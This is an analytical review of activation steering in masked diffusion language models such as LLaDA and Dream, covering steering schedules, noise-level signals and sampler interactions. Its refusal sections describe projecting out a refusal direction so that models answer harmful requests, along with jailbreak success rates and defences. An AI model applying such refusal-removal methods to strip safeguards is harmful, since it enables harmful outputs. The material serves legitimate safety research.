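The first row supports adaptive steering, and the advantage over the interval-only schedule suggests that graded strengths can help in text. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, by contrast, found that smoothly varying the guidance weight did no better than switching it on and off. But neighbouring points in each comparison come from the same curves, so 82.2% of 482 comparisons is weaker evidence than the same percentage of 482 independent tests.

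The last row is harder to reconcile with the first. If quality always fell as control rose, a method with better quality at equal control would also have more control at equal quality. Suppose that at 80% control, adaptive steering has a fluency of 3.0 and uniform steering 2.8. Strengthening adaptive steering until its fluency also fell to 2.8 would then raise its control above 80%. The results don't fit this pattern, so some of the curves must flatten or cross, probably because control often reaches nearly 100% and stays there while quality continues to fall. In that range, the methods have almost the same control at equal quality.

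### Better timing or less steering?

The 97.5% in the middle row is less impressive than it looks, because the adaptive schedule usually steers less than the uniform one at the same α, and never more. Its multiplier is at most 1, and with eight stretches it averages 1/(8 × largest share). If the largest share is 71%, as for topic at MDLM's deepest layer, the average is only 0.18. Almost any schedule with so little steering would do less damage than the uniform one.

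The same problem affects the test of the theorem. Zhou and colleagues measure how concentrated a growth profile is with

η = K · Σ f_b²

where K is the number of stretches and f_b is each stretch's share. An even profile has η = 1, and growth in a single stretch gives η = K. If growth shares match the true gains and all costs are equal, η is the same as ρ². Properties with a higher η should therefore benefit more from the adaptive schedule.

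On MDLM, SEDD and LLaDA, the three properties ranked in exactly the predicted order, and on Dream they partly did. Zhou and colleagues calculate a probability of about 0.007 that random rankings would match the prediction this well. But this result uses perplexity for three models and fluency for LLaDA. Using fluency for all four, the order no longer matches exactly on MDLM and SEDD, and the same calculation gives about 0.06.

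The profiles are also inconsistent with the η values used in the test. For sentiment on LLaDA, 72% of growth falls in one of eight stretches, which implies an η of at least 4.2, but the test uses 1.68. For topic on MDLM, the share is 71%, which implies at least 4.1, but the test uses 2.58. The test values probably come from other layers, where growth was less concentrated. If so, the test does not compare the concentrated profiles at the deepest layers with the gains.

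More importantly, the test compares quality at equal α, while the theorem concerns effect at equal cost. A more concentrated profile generally has a lower average multiplier and so steers less. The predicted ranking could therefore appear even if timing made no difference. The comparison at equal control avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that timing matters.

A shuffled schedule would separate the two explanations. It would assign the adaptive schedule's multipliers to the wrong stretches, keeping the total amount of steering the same. If the adaptive schedule gave better quality than the shuffled one at equal control, the benefit would have to come from its timing. On Dream, the shuffle should cover only the steps that fill positions, since the others may have no effect.

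When several properties are steered at once, the amount of steering can matter more than its timing. Zhou and colleagues steered combinations of properties on Dream, and fluency averaged 1.34 with adaptive steering, compared with 1.69 with uniform steering. When they reduced the strength for the properties that were easier to steer, setting topic to 0.4 times the strength of sentiment, the adaptive schedule's fluency rose by 0.70 points and control stayed about the same.

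## Does a vector measured at one denoising step fit the others?

Zhou and colleagues chose their steering features from partly masked texts, but used them from the first step, when every word is masked, to the last. Many steering methods for text models have a similar mismatch. Researchers measure a vector on finished text, or on a prompt with no answer, and then apply it to the activations of partly masked answers.

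A vector measured at one denoising step may not fit the others, because the direction that represents a concept may change as the text fills in. The vector may also contain information about how much of the text is complete, so that steering towards positive sentiment also makes the activations look like those of a nearly finished answer. In image models, one constant set of vectors did almost as well as a set that changed between steps. But image models usually receive the noise level as an input, whereas LLaDA and Dream do not.

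### How a text model represents its own progress

A masked model does not need the noise level t as an input because the visible words determine the best guess. If words are masked at random, knowing t would not help fill the blanks in "The ferry leaves at □ □". The model could also estimate t by counting the masks.

Rulli and colleagues tested whether Dream and LLaDA-1.5, a later version of LLaDA, internally represent the share of filled tokens. At every layer, they trained a small neural network to predict this share from the activation at a single position. This probe can succeed only if each activation contains information about the whole answer. In LLaDA, the probes explained more than half of the variance at every layer (an R² above 0.5). If noise levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an R² of 0.5 means a typical error of about 0.20, compared with 0.29 for always guessing 0.5. The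 noise level can therefore be estimated at least roughly from a single activation. Activations at masks were slightly more informative than those at visible words.

Linear probes predicted the noise level well from the early and middle layers but failed in the last few. Averages over many texts gave a clearer signal, because averaging cancels most of what is specific to one text and keeps what depends on the noise level. Rulli and colleagues divided denoising into 100 noise levels and averaged each layer's activations at each level, which gave 3,200 mean vectors in total for LLaDA and 2,800 for Dream. When they applied the already trained probes to these averages, the predictions correlated with the true noise level at 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.96 in Dream.

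A layer's mean vectors form a smooth curve, and in most layers a single direction accounts for over 90% of the variation among them.

### Changing the signal

Write μ_t for the mean vector at noise level t. To make activations at level t resemble those at another level s, Rulli and colleagues swapped one mean for the other:

h' = h − μ_t + μ_s

They applied the swap at all positions, and it had the strongest effects in the last layers, such as layer 29 of 32 in LLaDA and layer 25 of 28 in Dream. Moving the signal towards the end of generation made the models more confident and lowered the entropy of their predictions, a measure of how widely probability is spread over possible words. Moving it towards the start had the opposite effect. The predictions also changed more when s was farther from t. Random vectors of the same length changed the predictions about half as much and had no consistent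 effect on confidence.

Rulli and colleagues conclude that the models use an internal representation of progress, but the results also have a simpler explanation. A model is usually more confident late in generation because it has more words to base its predictions on. The late mean vectors would reflect this confidence even if no layer tracked progress, and adding one three layers before the output could sharpen the predictions directly. Under either explanation, a steering vector that contains this component will change the model's confidence, and therefore which tokens the sampler keeps.

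The signal matters for accuracy too, at least in Dream. Rulli and colleagues imposed fixed noise levels while the models solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test:

| Noise level imposed | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 68.8% |
| 0.99 | 81.6% | 51.6% |
| 0.75 | 81.0% | 61.5% |
| 0.50 | 83.1% | 59.5% |
| 0.25 | 84.1% | 56.9% |
| 0 | 81.0% | 23.1% |

They attribute much of Dream's collapse at level 0 to end-of-text tokens. Dream placed some near the start of the answer, then filled the rest with more. The mean vectors therefore reflect which words are likely at each stage, as well as how many are missing.

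### Removing progress from a steering vector

Here is an invented illustration. Suppose activations have two dimensions, one for sentiment and one for progress. Averaged over equal numbers of positive and negative texts, the activation is (0, 4) at t = 0.6 and (0, 8) at t = 0.2. A positive text adds 2 to the first number, and a negative text subtracts 2. Someone records the positive texts at t = 0.2 and the negative ones at t = 0.6:

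| | Positive texts, t = 0.2 | Negative texts, t = 0.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | (2, 8) | (−2, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Mean for that noise level | (0, 8) | (0, 4) | – |
| After subtracting the mean | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (4, 0) |

The uncorrected vector (4, 4) contains equal amounts of sentiment and progress. Adding it at t = 0.6 would raise the second number from 4 to 8, the same effect as replacing μ_0.6 with μ_0.2. Subtracting the mean for each noise level first leaves only the sentiment.

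The means must come from a balanced mix of texts. If the mean at t = 0.2 came only from positive texts, it would be (2, 8), and subtracting it would remove the positive group's sentiment as well as its progress.

Recording both groups at the same noise level is simpler, because the progress component then cancels in the difference. Mismatches mostly arise when researchers record activations during generation. For example, step 32 of a 64-step run and step 32 of a 256-step run are usually at very different noise levels.

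Some concepts overlap with progress, so removing the progress component would weaken their vectors. For example, a vector for short answers should make end-of-text tokens more likely, which is also part of the progress signal in Dream. If sentiment has a different direction at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.2, no single vector will fit both steps, even after subtracting the means or matching the noise levels of the two groups.

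### Early layers and late layers

Changing the progress signal in early layers had little more effect than adding random vectors. To find out why, Rulli and colleagues changed the signal at layer 6 of LLaDA and applied their probes to the later layers. The probes' predictions gradually returned to nearly their normal values by the last layers. The main exception was a shift to noise level 0, which sometimes persisted through the whole network.

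That shift persisted most in the early steps. Rulli and colleagues infer that the model's ability to correct a change depends on the denoising step. But a swap to level 0 is a larger change at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.1. Using vectors of equal length at every step would separate the effect of the step from that of the size of the change.

The swap leaves the input unchanged, so later layers can recompute the noise level from the masks. This correction is a reason to steer in later layers, but it may not happen for every concept. If a vector adds positive sentiment to an answer that is still entirely masked, for example, the input may contain nothing from which later layers could restore the original value.

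Correction by later layers could even be useful for a vector that contains both sentiment and progress, because those layers might remove the unwanted progress component and keep the sentiment. The same vector added at layer 29 would have its full effect on confidence, so removing the progress component from the vector matters most when steering in late layers.

### One vector for all noise levels

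Shnaidman and colleagues run the model once on each prompt, without an answer or any masks. They take the difference between the mean activations of two groups of prompts and use it as the steering direction at every step, layer and position. Neither group contains masks, so the difference should not reflect how far denoising has progressed. The remaining risk is that the concept's direction changes once a partly masked answer follows the prompt.

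That risk is probably smaller for a property of the request than for a property of the answer, because the prompt stays fully visible throughout generation, while the sentiment of an answer depends on words that do not exist at the start. Shnaidman and colleagues also choose among many candidate directions by testing them during generation, which rules out those that work only on the bare prompt. Their result therefore shows that at least one direction also works during generation, but not that most do.

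Aigueperse provides an example with sentiment, a property of the answer. The vectors were computed from 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative Amazon reviews, apparently with no words masked, and were used to steer LLaDA and Dream as they wrote reviews starting from masks. On Dream, steering towards negative sentiment raised a classifier's average negative-sentiment score from 0.30 to 0.44, so a vector from finished text can influence unfinished text. The experiment did not include a vector measured at matching noise levels, which might have had a larger effect.

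### ILRR computes a new shift at every step

Avrahami and Nachmani (2026), in *ILRR*, avoid the mismatch by measuring the shift during generation. The user supplies a reference text with the desired property, such as a cheerful paragraph. At each step, the method masks the reference to the current noise level and runs the model on both the reference and the unfinished answer. In selected layers, it then changes the answer's activations by

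h_answer' = h_answer + α(A(h_reference) − A(h_answer))

The operator A replaces each activation with the average over a window of about six neighbouring positions. Suppose one number in an activation is 2, the average in its window is 1, and the reference's average is 4. With α = 1, the number becomes 2 + (4 − 1) = 5. The local average rises to match the reference's, and the number stays 1 above it. Averaging is meant to transfer sentiment without copying particular words. With windows of four or fewer positions, the output copied more phrases from the reference.

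The reference and the answer have about the same share of masks, so the progress component should mostly cancel. The match is not exact because the method masks each word of the reference at random. In a 50-word reference at t = 0.5, the number of masks typically varies by 3 or 4. The sampler also chooses which words of the answer to reveal, and it may reveal the predictable ones first.

ILRR has no effect at the first step (t = 1) because the reference and the answer are both entirely masks, so their activations are identical and the shift is zero. This matters little in a run of 50 steps with one token per step, but if the model wrote the same 50 tokens in five steps, it would choose the first ten without steering. A vector computed in advance can steer from the first step.

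Avrahami and Nachmani compared ILRR with methods that generate several candidates and favour those that score well. They used 15 short openings, such as "The pizza" and "The lake", and measured how often a classifier found the desired property:

| Model and length | Property | Best comparison method | ILRR, weakest to strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, 50 tokens | Positive | 69.4% | 97.7% to 100% |
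| LLaDA, 50 tokens | Toxic | 9.0% | 45.4% to 71.2% |
| MDLM, 50 tokens | Positive | 37.4% | 43.4% to 65.2% |
| MDLM, 50 tokens | Toxic | 3.8% | 4.7% to 15.9% |
| MDLM, 512 tokens | Positive | 26.0% | 43.7% to 58.4% |
| MDLM, 512 tokens | Toxic | 3.0% | 3.8% to 12.1% |

They chose toxicity because these models rarely produce it without steering. ILRR can also reduce toxicity. With 20 harmless references shared among 791 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, it lowered LLaDA's share of toxic continuations from 40.9% to 8.0%, compared with 13.2% for the best of four unsteered attempts.

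These gains are large, but they do not show that matching the noise level is necessary. None of the comparison methods used a fixed steering vector or had access to the reference texts. A better comparison would compute one average shift from the same references in advance and apply it at every step. This would also take less compute than ILRR, which runs the network on two texts at every step.

A single reference also brings more than the intended property. In an average over thousands of reviews, differences of topic and wording mostly cancel, but here they remain. Avrahami and Nachmani altered the references for positive sentiment on LLaDA, with these results:

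| Reference text | Positive outputs | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.3% | 4.2 |
| Repeats one idea | 84.0% | 2.1 |
| Words in random order | 61.3% | 2.2 |
| Turns negative halfway through | 46.7% | 3.9 |
| Half the words replaced by full stops | 45.3% | 1.8 |

The last row is consistent with ILRR masking half of the reference at t = 0.5, because the model has learned to treat a mask as a missing word but processes a full stop as part of the text.

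For long answers, Avrahami and Nachmani stretch a reference of about 60 tokens over 512 positions and vary the steering strength in a wave along the text. In one test, the wave reached 50.0% accuracy with a perplexity of 82.3, compared with 72.0% and 142.4 for full strength everywhere. The wave averages half the full strength, so its lower perplexity may come partly from weaker steering, as with Zhou and colleagues' schedules.

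Steering worked best in the middle to late layers. At layer 6 of LLaDA, the activations of positive and negative references overlapped, but at layer 20 they were clearly separate. The overlap is a second reason to avoid early layers, independent of later correction. Steering in the early steps changed sentiment more than steering in the late steps, even though the shift is zero at the first step.

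### Matching the spread of activations

A difference in means measures how far apart the centres of two groups are, but not how widely each group is spread. Optimal transport finds the map that turns one distribution into another with the least total squared movement. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodriguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to steering and shows that most earlier methods amount to shifting the mean.

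*An Optimal Transport View of Activation Steering In Masked Diffusion Models* (Lek, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to LLaDA and Dream with an affine map, which multiplies the activation by a matrix M and adds a fixed vector b:

T(h) = Mh + b

Addition is the case where M is the identity matrix I and b = αv, and projection is the case where M = I − vvᵀ and b = 0. Lek and colleagues choose M and b so that the steered activations match both the mean and the covariance of the target group. The covariance describes how widely the activations vary in each direction and how their coordinates vary together. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) notes that if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, the optimal map only shifts the activations by the difference in means. *MidSteer* (2026) also treats steering as an affine map and shows that standard concept removal is a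 special case of LEACE, a method that removes a concept while changing the activations as little as possible.

With one dimension, the optimal map for normal distributions is

T(h) = m_target + (σ_target/σ_source)(h − m_source)

where m is a group's mean and σ its standard deviation. Suppose the source group has mean −2 and standard deviation 2, and the target group has mean 2 and standard deviation 1:

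| Activation h | After adding 4 | After the optimal map |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 | 3 |

Simple addition and the map both move the average to 2, but only the map also narrows the spread to match the target group's. After simple addition, an activation that started at 0 is two standard deviations above the target mean, where the model may have seen few examples.

Lek and colleagues report that their map improved instruction following by 6.5 to 11.9 percentage points across LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, with no added overhead during generation. Aigueperse tried a simpler version that adjusts each number in the activation separately. On Dream, it raised the score for negative sentiment from 0.30 to 0.42, compared with 0.44 for the plain difference in means. Each method ran at only one strength, so these scores are weak evidence about which is better.

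Matching the spread of activations as well as their mean can make steering more sensitive to the noise level. Suppose that all activations are lower by 2 at an earlier step, so the source mean is −4 and the target mean is 0. Adding 4 still moves the source mean to 0. The map fitted at the later step moves it to 1, because it rescales the drop caused by denoising progress as if that drop were part of the concept. Projection has a similar problem because it removes any progress component that lies along v. In this example, updating both means to the current noise level corrects the map, so that it moves −4 to 0.

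A fuller test of the mismatch would be to measure one vector at each of t = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, then apply each vector at all three noise levels with the total strength held constant. If each vector works no better at the noise level where it was measured than at the other two, one measurement is enough for the whole run.

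## At which steps does steering change refusal?

Refusal is easier to time than sentiment or style because models usually refuse in the same few words. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave LLaDA two sets of harmful requests and found that 97% of its safe answers followed the pattern "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that". They then recorded when "sorry" and "can't" were most often the model's top guess. In both LLaDA and Dream, this happened within the first 8% of the steps and the first 8% of the answer's positions. Refusal can therefore be detected early, and steering experiments can show how long it can still be changed.

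### Removing refusal from LLaDA

By comparing requests that each model refused with harmless ones, Shnaidman and colleagues found a refusal direction in LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and MMaDA, a diffusion model that handles images as well as text. When they projected the direction out at every denoising step, the share of LLaDA's answers to harmful requests that a safety classifier rated safe fell from nearly all to less than a fifth. MMaDA is a weaker test because it refused only about a quarter of these requests before steering. A direction found with English prompts also worked on Chinese ones, so it does not depend on the English wording of a refusal. It had no measurable effect on the autoregressive Llama 3.

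They then limited steering in LLaDA to k steps at a time:

| Steps steered | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|
| First k steps of every block | Largest, with each added step contributing less |
| Last k steps of every block | Small, until k is large enough to include fairly early steps |
| Every k-th step | In between, and roughly constant beyond k = 5 |
| First k steps of the first block only | About the same as the first k steps of every block |

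If the third schedule starts at the first step of each block, it steers few other steps when k is large. Shnaidman and colleagues conclude that the first step accounts for most of the effect.

The first two schedules steer the same number of steps, but they may not change activations by the same amount, because projection removes only the component an activation already has along the refusal direction. If that component is smaller late in generation, late projection changes activations less. Adding a vector of the same length at every steered step instead would avoid this problem.

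### Early steps or opening words?

A refusal usually comes at the start of the answer, and LLaDA fills its blocks from left to right. The schedule test therefore simultaneously varies the denoising step and the part of the answer that the model is writing.

Suppose LLaDA writes 128 tokens in four blocks of 32, one token per step, and fills the first block roughly from left to right. The eight or so tokens of "I'm sorry, but I can't assist" are in place after about eight steps, and the sampler never changes them. Steering in the last 24 steps of that block, or in the three later blocks, would come too late to prevent the refusal. The four schedules would then rank much as they did even if early steps were not inherently easier to steer. An autoregressive model, which has no denoising steps, could show the same pattern if it were steered only while writing its first eight tokens.

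The left-to-right tendency extends beyond the order of the blocks. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, had LLaDA write 128 tokens in 32 steps and recorded the average position of the tokens it filled at each step. That position rose almost linearly for both ordinary and harmful requests. Dream and MMaDA also tended strongly to fill their answers from left to right.

Wang and colleagues separated step from position by placing the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't help you" in the masked answer before denoising began. They used the instruction-following models and also the base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or refuse. The table shows the share of the base models' answers that a safety classifier judged unsafe:

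| Where the refusal starts | LLaDA base | Dream base |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal inserted | 86% | 66% |
| Token 1 | 8% | 11% |
| Token 16 | 17% | 25% |
| Token 32 | 35% | 36% |
| Token 64 | 35% | 49% |
| Token 96 | 42% | 60% |

The refusal sentence is present from the first step in every case, so timing cannot explain the differences between positions. Position clearly matters, especially in Dream, where a refusal at token 96 lowered the unsafe share by only six points. The same placement halved it in LLaDA. Wang and colleagues conclude that words fixed in the early steps influence safety wherever they appear. But they never inserted the sentence late in this test, so the results cannot show that early insertion works better. The classifier may also have rated some answers as safe partly because they contained the inserted refusal.

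In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the step at which they intervened, from 1 to 64. At the chosen step, they looked for a masked position where the model's top guess was "sorry" or "can't" and fixed the word there. If they found no such position, they changed nothing. Intervening in the first few steps made the base models safer, but the benefit largely disappeared after step 8. Fewer positions remain masked late in generation, so late interventions probably happened less often. Inserting the same sentence at token 96 at steps 1, 16 and 64 would vary the step without changing the position.

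### Why prompt tokens matter

Shnaidman and colleagues also steered the prompt and the answer separately. Steering the prompt tokens produced most of the effect, and steering only the answer did little. This makes the weakness of late steering more puzzling, because the model processes the whole prompt at every step. Steering can therefore remove the refusal direction from the prompt as easily at the last step as at the first.

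The unfinished answer, by contrast, changes from step to step. Late in the run, its opening words may already be fixed, leaving no refusal to prevent, or the words already written may influence the model more than the prompt does. Prompt tokens similarly lose influence during generation in the image model FLUX.1-schnell. One could test these explanations by masking the opening again near the end of the run, keeping the rest of the answer, and steering the prompt while the model rewrites the opening. If steering still had no effect, fixed opening words could not be the whole explanation.

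The schedule test steered the prompt and answer tokens together, so it doesn't show whether steering only the answer tokens would work better at some steps than at others.

### Adding refusal, and testing Dream

Shnaidman and colleagues only tested removing refusal, and they did not test Dream. Adding refusal may work at different steps. To prevent a refusal, steering has to act before the model writes the opening of its answer, but a model that has begun to comply can still refuse halfway through.

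Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, add a refusal vector in LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream. To compute it, they pair a refusing answer with a complying one to the same request, mask the same positions in both, and take the difference between their average activations at the masked positions. Using the same positions gives both answers the same noise level, which avoids the mismatch described in the previous section. They repeat the calculation with 30%, 50%, 70% and 80% of the answer masked and average the four directions.

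During generation, they add the vector only at masked positions and reset its strength at every step by multiplying it by

g = (s − τ)/δ, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here s measures how far the current activations point along a second direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests. The threshold τ is 7 for LLaDA. If the width δ were 2, an s of 8 would give half the full strength, and an s of 7 or less would give none.

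The full method also checks the first block and rewrites it if it looks unsafe. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, it reduced the average share of unsafe answers across three kinds of attack from 41.4% to 22.7% for LLaDA, but only from 18.5% to 17.3% for Dream. In a separate test on LLaDA with one kind of attack, leaving out the steering raised the unsafe share by about ten points, from 63.4% to 73.5%.

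Lee and colleagues do not compare steering in early and late steps, but they do vary when the safety check runs on Dream. Checking after a quarter of the generation left 59.3% of answers unsafe, compared with 76% when the check came at the end. This favours acting early, but it is evidence about when to rewrite an answer rather than when to steer it.

They vary the strength because, in LLaDA's first block, activations aligned only weakly with a harm-related direction at first and more strongly in the middle and late steps. If the multiplier g follows the same pattern, steering is weakest in the steps where Shnaidman and colleagues found it most effective. Comparing the method with steering at a constant strength that adds up to the same total would show whether weaker early steering makes the method less safe.

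In Dream, refusal words appear early, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that topic, sentiment and style all form late. Refusal may differ from those properties, or they may have formed late because Zhou and colleagues used 256 steps to write 64 tokens. Repeating Shnaidman and colleagues' LLaDA schedule test on Dream, with one step per token, would help decide between these explanations.

### Do later steps make an answer safer?

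He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, argue that denoising gradually suppresses unsafe content. At each step, they sampled several guesses from LLaDA-1.5 and measured the share that contained no standard safety phrase, such as a refusal. This share, which they call the distance to safety, fell over the run. They propose that each step multiplies the distance by some factor below 1. If the factor were 0.95 at every step, a distance of 0.8 would fall to about 0.15 after 32 steps.

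This is an assumption based on the curve, which has another possible explanation. If 30% of a model's answers end up harmful, then at any step the average chance of a harmful ending across all its unfinished answers is also 30%, because 30% of them will end that way. A falling average must therefore measure something else. Guesses made from a mostly masked answer are often garbled, and a garbled refusal that lacks the standard phrases is counted as unsafe. The curve may thus show refusals becoming readable, with no change in how many answers end safely.

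He and colleagues also saw words of agreement appear in early steps and give way to a refusal later. Any words that disappeared must have been guesses that the sampler masked again, like "train" in the ferry example. Refusal words can also give way to an unsafe answer. Wang and colleagues found that a refusal word had been the top guess at one or more of the first 16 positions in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers and 96% of Dream's, but the sampler kept such a word in only 4% and 2% of them. In LLaDA's safe answers, refusal words kept at least a small probability for an average of 21 steps in a row, compared with seven in its unsafe answers.

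Once the sampler has kept a harmful word, later steps seem to have little effect on it, though they can replace guesses the sampler discarded. Lee and colleagues tracked kept tokens whose activations pointed strongly along the harm-related direction. After 96 more steps, this was still true of 72% of those tokens in successful attacks and 60% in failed ones.

If so, the same model could be safer or less safe depending on which guesses its sampler keeps. Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models* by comparing the two kinds of generation. They find that the sampling strategy affects safety separately from what the model has learned. They also track refusal in the activations at each step and report that, during harmful answers, the activations can move partway back towards refusal without this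 showing in the text. A detector based on this signal recognizes attacks it has not seen.

Wang and colleagues used their observation to build a defence that needs no steering vector. If refusal words stay probable enough for three steps in a row early in the run, and more probable than words of agreement, the sampler immediately keeps a refusal word. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the defence reduced the share of unsafe answers from 28.8% to 23.3% on LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% on Dream, while accuracy on school mathematics fell by less than half a point.

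### The case for the middle of the answer

Xie and colleagues think the middle of the answer matters more for safety than its opening. Before denoising began, they placed text complying with a harmful request at different positions in the answer, and later positions led to more harmful answers. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test and found the opposite.

Different wording may explain part of the conflict. Wang and colleagues used the same sentence at every position, whereas Xie and colleagues used one set of phrases at the start and another in the middle. This difference does not explain why harm also increased between earlier and later middle positions. The teams also used different requests, answer lengths and judges, so only repeating the experiments with these held constant could resolve the conflict. Neither result identifies a critical step, because all the inserted text was present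 from the beginning of denoising.

Xie and colleagues also trained LLaDA to place a refusal between the 20th and 60th tokens, followed by a marker that ends the answer. They gave a comparison model the same training for its opening tokens. They then tested eight kinds of attack on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The average success rate, as measured by their own judge, was 73% against the original model, 30% against the model trained on the opening tokens and 7% against the model trained on the middle tokens.

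In a 128-token answer filled steadily from left to right, the model writes the 20th to 60th tokens between about 16% and 47% of the way through the run, so these tokens do not correspond to the middle steps. The training also changes weights that act at every step.

Such a model would help separate the effect of the denoising step from the effect of token position. With blocks of 32 tokens, a refusal that starts at token 40 starts in the second block. If Shnaidman and colleagues' result depends on the refusal's position, steering the second block should matter more in this model than it did in the original. If steering the first block still had the most effect, early steps would matter for some reason other than position.

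### Training a model to recover

Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, attribute the difficulty of correcting a harmful answer late in denoising to safety training, which normally starts from a fully masked answer. The model therefore isn't trained to refuse after harmful words have appeared. To address this, they start some training runs from partly masked harmful answers and reward the model for finishing safely. They move the starting point later as training proceeds, because the model learns poorly if it faces the hardest cases first.

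They tested LLaDA on unfinished answers that already contained parts of a harmful response. The table shows the share of finished answers that GPT-4o judged harmful, in runs of 128 steps:

| Harmful text present after step | Original model | Trained from full masks | Trained to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 44.0% | 22.0% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 68.7% | 49.0% | 3.0% |
| 16 | 88.7% | 76.7% | 8.3% |
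| 32 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 50.7% |

The middle column gives results for training with the same reward but always starting from a fully masked answer, so most of the improvement comes from the practice in recovering. LLaDA's average score on 11 general tests barely changed.

In the original model, harm increases with later starting steps, but later starting points also contain more harmful text, from a single token after step 1 to roughly a quarter of the answer after step 32. The increase therefore does not necessarily contradict the finding that early words matter most. One token at the first step was enough to raise the share of harmful answers from 2% to 17%, and *DiffuGuard* likewise reports that the safety of early tokens decisively influences the final answer.

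The last column shows that retraining can change this influence. After 16 steps, the original model nearly always continued the harmful answer, while the retrained one usually recovered. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) goes further and avoids choosing a step. It masks training texts at random and teaches the model to produce an end-of-text token wherever harmful content appears, so that the defence works in any filling order and at any step.

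The last step at which steering can change refusal may therefore also depend on training. To test this, one could add the same refusal vector after step 16 to the original LLaDA and to the version trained to recover, starting both from the same unfinished harmful answers. The vector's strength would have to be low, since the retrained model already recovers from most of these answers without steering.

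## How does steering strength interact with remasking?

A steering vector changes the network's predictions, and the sampler selects which of them to keep in the text. Most samplers rank predictions by some measure of confidence, which steering changes along with their content. A stronger vector can therefore change the order in which the sampler fills in tokens, so that later steps start from a different partial text.

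No experiment appears to vary steering strength and the remasking rule together. Aigueperse came closest by changing the rule with and without steering, but held each vector at one strength and left the joint comparison to future work. How the two interact must therefore be inferred from how samplers work and from separate experiments.

### How samplers choose what to keep

Remasking rules differ in how they rank the masked positions. Random order ignores the predictions. The highest-confidence rule ranks positions by the probability of their most likely word. The largest-margin rule subtracts the probability of the second most likely word, so a close contest ranks low. The lowest-entropy rule favours positions where a few words share nearly all the probability. The last three rules can disagree:

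| Position | Probabilities of the possible words | Confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.50, then five words at 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

The highest-confidence rule would fill position 1 first, the largest-margin rule position 2, and the lowest-entropy rule position 3.

The order in which tokens are unmasked can greatly affect accuracy. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang and colleagues ran Dream on 800 school mathematics problems with one token per step. It solved 8% in random order, 56% with the largest-margin rule and 59% with the lowest-entropy rule. But confidence isn't a good guide for every model. *DiLaDiff* (2026) reports that the small model MDLM kept repeating words such as "the" when sampling prioritised high-confidence tokens, a problem that larger models such as LLaDA mostly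 avoid.

When positions are filled in random order, steering can change which word fills a position but not when it is filled. The same is true of the left-to-right rule in *Thinking Out of Order* (2026), under which the model predicts every position but fills them in sequence. Either rule could serve as a control for testing whether steering works partly by changing the order in which positions are filled.

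### Why weak steering can delay a word

Suppose the sentence "The crossing was □" has only two possible endings, "pleasant" and "awful". The network prefers "pleasant" by one logit, the unit of the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. A lead of one logit gives a probability of e/(1 + e), or 0.73. Each unit of steering strength adds one logit to "awful". Two other masked positions have confidences of 0.80 and 0.60, which steering leaves alone:

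| Steering strength | Leading word | Confidence | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | pleasant | 0.73 | 2nd |
| 1 | tie | 0.50 | 3rd |
| 2 | awful | 0.73 | 2nd |
| 3 | awful | 0.88 | 1st |

As strength rises, the position first drops down the ranking and then climbs to the top. This is idealised, since a real vector shifts thousands of words by different amounts at every steered position. But something similar should happen wherever steering works against the model's first choice.

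The delay matters because the sampler adds other words in the meantime. If it first adds "and the crew were friendly", the network may return to "pleasant" despite the steering. At strength 3, the sampler keeps "awful" before adding the rest of the sentence, which then has to fit it. Doubling the strength could therefore more than double the effect on the finished text.

The length of the delay depends on the rule. A position split evenly between two words has a margin of 0, the lowest possible, so the largest-margin rule leaves it until last. Its entropy is only 0.69, so the lowest-entropy rule would fill it before position 1 in the first table.

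Steering strength also affects how fast the answer fills in samplers that keep every guess above a fixed confidence. With a threshold of 0.7, the position stays blank at strength 1 but fills immediately at strength 3. The progress signal raises confidence, so a vector that contains it could make the whole answer fill faster. An adaptive schedule, which varies the strength, could also reorder the positions from one step to the next.

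### When the sampler ranks the word it drew

At a temperature above zero, LLaDA's sampler draws a word at random for each masked position, according to the predicted probabilities. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Gets Unmasked?* that the default rule then ranks positions by the probability of the drawn word, not of the most likely word. An unlikely word therefore tends to be remasked, and the sampler draws again at a later step. At temperature zero, the sampler always takes the most likely word, so the two probabilities are the same.

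Che and colleagues studied remasking without steering, in stories about people in 60 occupations. They estimate that LLaDA's remasking rule multiplies the odds of the likelier option by about 2.3, which would lower a 40% option to 22%. If the same factor applied under steering, raising the target word's probability from 40% to 60% would raise its share in the finished texts from 22% to 78%. Steering would therefore seem weak until the target word became the likelier option, and surprisingly strong after that.

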